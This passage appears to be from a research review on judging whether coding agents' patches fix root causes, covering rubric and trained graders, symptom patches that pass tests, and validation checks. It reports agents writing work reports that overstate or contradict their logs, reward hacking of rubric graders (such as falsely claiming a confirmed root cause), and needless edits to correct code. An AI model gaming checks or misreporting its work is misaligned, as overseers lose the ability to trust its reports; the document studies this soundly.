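| Tests that Claude wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Likeness to a patch that Claude wrote | 35.0% | 49.6% |
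| A model's opinion, without criteria | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| The official tests, the best possible result | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The score also separates passing from failing patches fairly well. Its *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, is 0.886 for Qwen3-32B's patches. But this measure counts a symptom patch as a success if it passes the tests.

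The patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 are more relevant. For a sample of 100 issues, GPT-5 sorted the objections to such patches and found 54% useful. Most of the useful ones concerned a missed root cause or an unhandled case. The other 46% were faulty, for instance because they insisted on one implementation. GPT-5 had also done the original grading, so people still need to confirm these figures.

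One of the patches was for Matplotlib, which crashed when a user saved a figure with a small plot set inside a larger one and asked for tight margins. Matplotlib had called the code that positions the inset without passing it a renderer, the object that measures what is on the page. Qwen3-32B's patch returns a box of zero size whenever the renderer is missing or measuring the inset causes an error. The crash stops and the official tests pass, but Matplotlib now leaves the inset out when it calculates the margins, so the saved picture is wrong. The patch failed the criteria, which required the inset to keep its size and position.

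Two other criteria for the same bug required the patch to set a particular attribute in a particular method. A patch that fetched the missing renderer from the figure would also work but would fail both criteria. So this rubric identifies the symptom patch but would also lower the score of a sound repair. Raghavendra and colleagues use the scores only to choose between finished patches, and they leave training to future work.

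### A grader trained on test results

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trains a grader instead of giving it written criteria. The grader reads the whole trajectory, including the output of the agent's commands, and answers yes or no to whether the agent resolved the issue. The probability of "yes" is the score. The training examples are trajectories labelled by whether the patch passed the fail-to-pass tests. Using this grader to choose among 32 attempts raised one model's result on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0%.

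A grader that is good at picking the best of several attempts can still be a bad reward for training. Two early versions improved this selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other. The grader used in the collapsed run often gave high scores to failing attempts and low scores to passing ones. This does little harm in selection if the top-scoring attempt is still good, but training uses every attempt's score. The grader was also poorly *calibrated*. About 90% of the attempts that a well-calibrated grader scores at 0.9 are correct.

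Shum and colleagues then added the finished grader's score to the test reward. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 51.8% when trained on the test reward alone. On SWE-bench-Live, the model resolved 22.4% of tasks with the combined reward, 20.0% with the test reward alone, and 12.0% with only a poorly calibrated grader's score.

Because the labels come from tests, the grader learns to approve any symptom patch that passes them. Its AUC of 0.75 to 0.78 also pools attempts at all 500 issues, so part of that score could come from recognising which issues are easy. For GRPO, the grader must distinguish between attempts at the same issue.

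| Grader | Reference patch | Project's code | Agent's steps | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | No | No | People's comparisons | 90% agreement |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | No | Yes, for writing the criteria | No | Official tests | AUC 0.886 |
| Shum and colleagues | No | Only what the agent opened | Yes | Official tests | AUC 0.75–0.78 |

None of these graders runs the patched program, and nobody has checked any of them against human judgements of whether the defect is gone.

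### Explanations written after the fact

A grader could also read the agent's own account of the bug, but agents often write that account after the work is done, and it may not match what they did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from agents to developers. In 37% of them, at least one claim went beyond the agent's own records or contradicted them. It also sorted 339 claims, mostly about finished work, that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. Of these, 25 presented a guess about a cause as fact.

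In one such case, an app played no sound. A helper agent suggested that one audio component might not be receiving any. In its final report, the main agent stated as fact that the component carries no audio. It had written a replacement that compiled, but compiling doesn't show why the app was silent. Sound returned later, when the program bypassed a whole group of components, but that didn't show which of them was at fault. A grader that read only the report would find a definite cause, a mechanism and a fix.

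*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the work. A grader relying on the report might therefore credit an agent for an investigation it planned but never carried out.

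Whether another model can catch such claims depends on the model and its instructions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5 check claims against the logs. In a sample of 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, human coding found 63 unsupported, but the model accepted 37 of them. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Yang, He and colleagues got much better results by giving GPT-6 Astra detailed guidance on what to look for. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they only asked the same model whether the report contained unfaithful claims, it found 60%. But checking claims against the records shows only whether the agent had evidence for its diagnosis. A correct guess made without evidence would fail, and a wrong diagnosis could pass if the agent's experiments were misleading.

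Some researchers hide the agent's reasoning from the grader. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label what agents did in each trajectory and found that the agents' written thoughts misled it. Without those thoughts, 80.5% of its labels were right, and it found 75% of the labels that people had assigned. Wu and colleagues also remove the reasoning. When the reward is for diagnosis, not all of the reasoning can be hidden, because the grader has to assess the agent's explanation.

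### What training does to a grader

An agent in training makes many thousands of attempts and repeats whatever scored well, including the grader's mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the problem as a sum:

grader's score = true quality + bias + random error

Graders are biased towards long answers, flattery and claims that the answer is correct. Training can raise an agent's score through these biases alone. For example, the agent might learn to say that it has confirmed the root cause, whether or not it has.

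Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on medical and scientific questions. They trained a model against one grader and had three stronger models check the results. Every 25 updates, they looked at the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit and counted those that all three of the stronger models rejected:

| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
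|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the stronger models on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones. These rates poorly predicted how often it would misjudge the answers that training produced.

The most common mistake, a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a requirement. For the date program, a criterion might ask the agent to name the swap and explain why 5 May still works, and a lenient grader would give full credit for naming the swap alone. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes less often, but a better grader didn't solve every problem. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate than the original model's. Models judging by the rubric preferred the trained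 model's answers, while models judging without it preferred the original model's.

An advantage of code is that tests can limit the damage from a grader's mistakes. Wu and colleagues set their bonus so that a failing patch can never outrank a passing one. But if a root-cause fix and a symptom patch both pass, the grader alone decides which ranks higher, so the tests give no protection in the case that matters most.

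*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a simple countermeasure of leaving out a random part of the criteria at each training step. Leaving out 30% to 50% worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing a rubric's flaws before training starts. With either method, an agent might learn to please the grader more slowly, but the reward would still depend on a model's assessment of the answer.

### Checks that need no opinion

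Some questions about a patch can be settled by running the program. Suppose two agents each make two edits to the date program. Both change the parser and say that this fixed the cause. Both also add a guard to the error handler, which swaps the two numbers back if the month is above 12. One agent's parser edit corrects the order of day and month, while the other's only removes stray spaces. A harness can undo each edit separately and rerun the program:

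| Version of the program | Real repair: 25 December | Real repair: 3 April | Cosmetic edit: 25 December | Cosmetic edit: 3 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both edits | right | right | right | wrong |
| Parser edit undone | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Guard removed | right | right | wrong | wrong |

Suppose two patches for a date parser each combine a parser edit with a guard that hides the failure, but only one of the parser edits fixes the cause. A grader can try to identify the real repair by undoing each parser edit and checking whether the failure returns. On the reported input, 25 December, it doesn't return for either patch because the guard still hides it. The check works on a related input, 3 April, which reaches the same defect without triggering the error handler, so only undoing the real repair changes the result. Removing the guard instead distinguishes the patches on both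 dates, because only the program with the real repair still works without it. Differential verification removes the whole patch at once, so it would show that both patches stop the reported failure but not which edit is responsible.

The Matplotlib patch shows why one check isn't enough. It consists only of two guards, so undoing both brings the crash back, just as undoing a real repair would. A sibling test has to save insets of different sizes and check where they appear in the picture, because checking only for a crash would miss the problem.

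These checks take little effort compared with expert review, but they have limits. Undoing one edit may break another that depends on it, which makes the run uninformative. Someone has to know the correct result for the sibling input. If a guard is there to handle bad input, such as a file containing 31 February, the result of removing it is not evidence against the patch. The agent should name the decisive edit and predict the result for a sibling input before the harness runs anything, so that it can't fit its explanation to the outcome.

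### Code with nothing to fix

A test of diagnosis should include cases where the right answer is that there is no bug. Gloaguen and colleagues built FixedBench from 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks by applying the maintainers' fix in advance. The agent gets the original issue and should leave the code alone, though it may add tests or comments. Five recent models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The instructions made a large difference to how often two of them correctly left the code alone:

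| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The issue only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce it, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Under the last two instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised in 79.5% and 81.0% of its trajectories that the bug was already fixed. But it edited the code more often when the instructions didn't mention that it could leave the code unchanged. An agent can have the right diagnosis and still submit a needless patch. The ordinary test reward wouldn't discourage this, because an unnecessary edit that breaks nothing still earns a reward of 1.

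The researchers also tested agents on 150 issues where a weaker model had already applied a wrong patch. Given only the issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 71% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%, although the official tests still failed. When the agents could report that the issue was gone, these figures rose to 81% and 94%. The issues were hard, and the agents resolved only about a quarter of them when they started from the original code. Still, the result is a bad sign for graders, because the agents usually failed to act on another model's faulty patch even though they had the project, its history and a working test setup.

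Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked two small models to fix the bugs in short contest programs, without tests or any record of earlier changes. These are the rates per pass in runs that began with a correct program:

| Model and type of edit | Wrong program repaired | Correct program broken |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one small edit | 6.2% | 29.3% |
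| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one small edit | 4.1% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | 1.6% | 9.9% |

If the rates in the first row held at every pass, the share of correct programs would settle at 6.2 ÷ (6.2 + 29.3), or about 17%. In runs that began with a wrong program, Gemini's repair rate when it rewrote the whole file was slightly higher than its breakage rate, at 10.1% against 7.3%. Some runs ended in a loop, with the model repeatedly adding and removing the same change.

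Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside Qwen2.5-7B that corresponds to its belief that a program contains a bug. When they suppressed the pattern, the model stopped editing, which kept it from breaking correct programs but also from repairing wrong ones. The pattern evidently reflects the model's belief, whether or not the bug is real. Both models are weak by current standards, so we can infer little about today's agents from the rates.

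### Validating a grader before training

Researchers should first test a grader on passing patches that people have sorted into root-cause fixes and others by running variants of each failure and reading the code. The set should include repairs that look nothing like the maintainers' fix, near-copies of that fix that contain a mistake, symptom patches with convincing explanations, and diagnoses of bugs that don't exist. Researchers could then swap the explanations between patches. The score for each patch should stay the same, but the score for its diagnosis should drop if the new explanation doesn't fit the code.

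The grader must also very rarely reject a real repair. Suppose 10 of every 100 passing patches are symptom patches, and a grader catches 8 of them but wrongly rejects 10% of the 90 repairs. It then rejects 9 repairs and 8 symptom patches, so more than half of its rejections are wrong. For 90% of its rejections to be right, it could reject only about 1% of the repairs. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1%, researchers would need to test the grader on about 300 repairs without a single wrong rejection, but the kernel grader's validation used only 79 patches in total.

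Passing these tests would justify a trial run of training, followed by a second validation on the trained agent's patches. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weak grader's scores kept rising after the stronger models' scores had levelled off, so the problem could not be detected from the reward alone. For code, researchers could keep the sibling inputs and the undo checks out of the reward and use them only for auditing. They would compare the agent with one trained for just as long on tests alone, and count how many of each agent's passing patches remove the defect.
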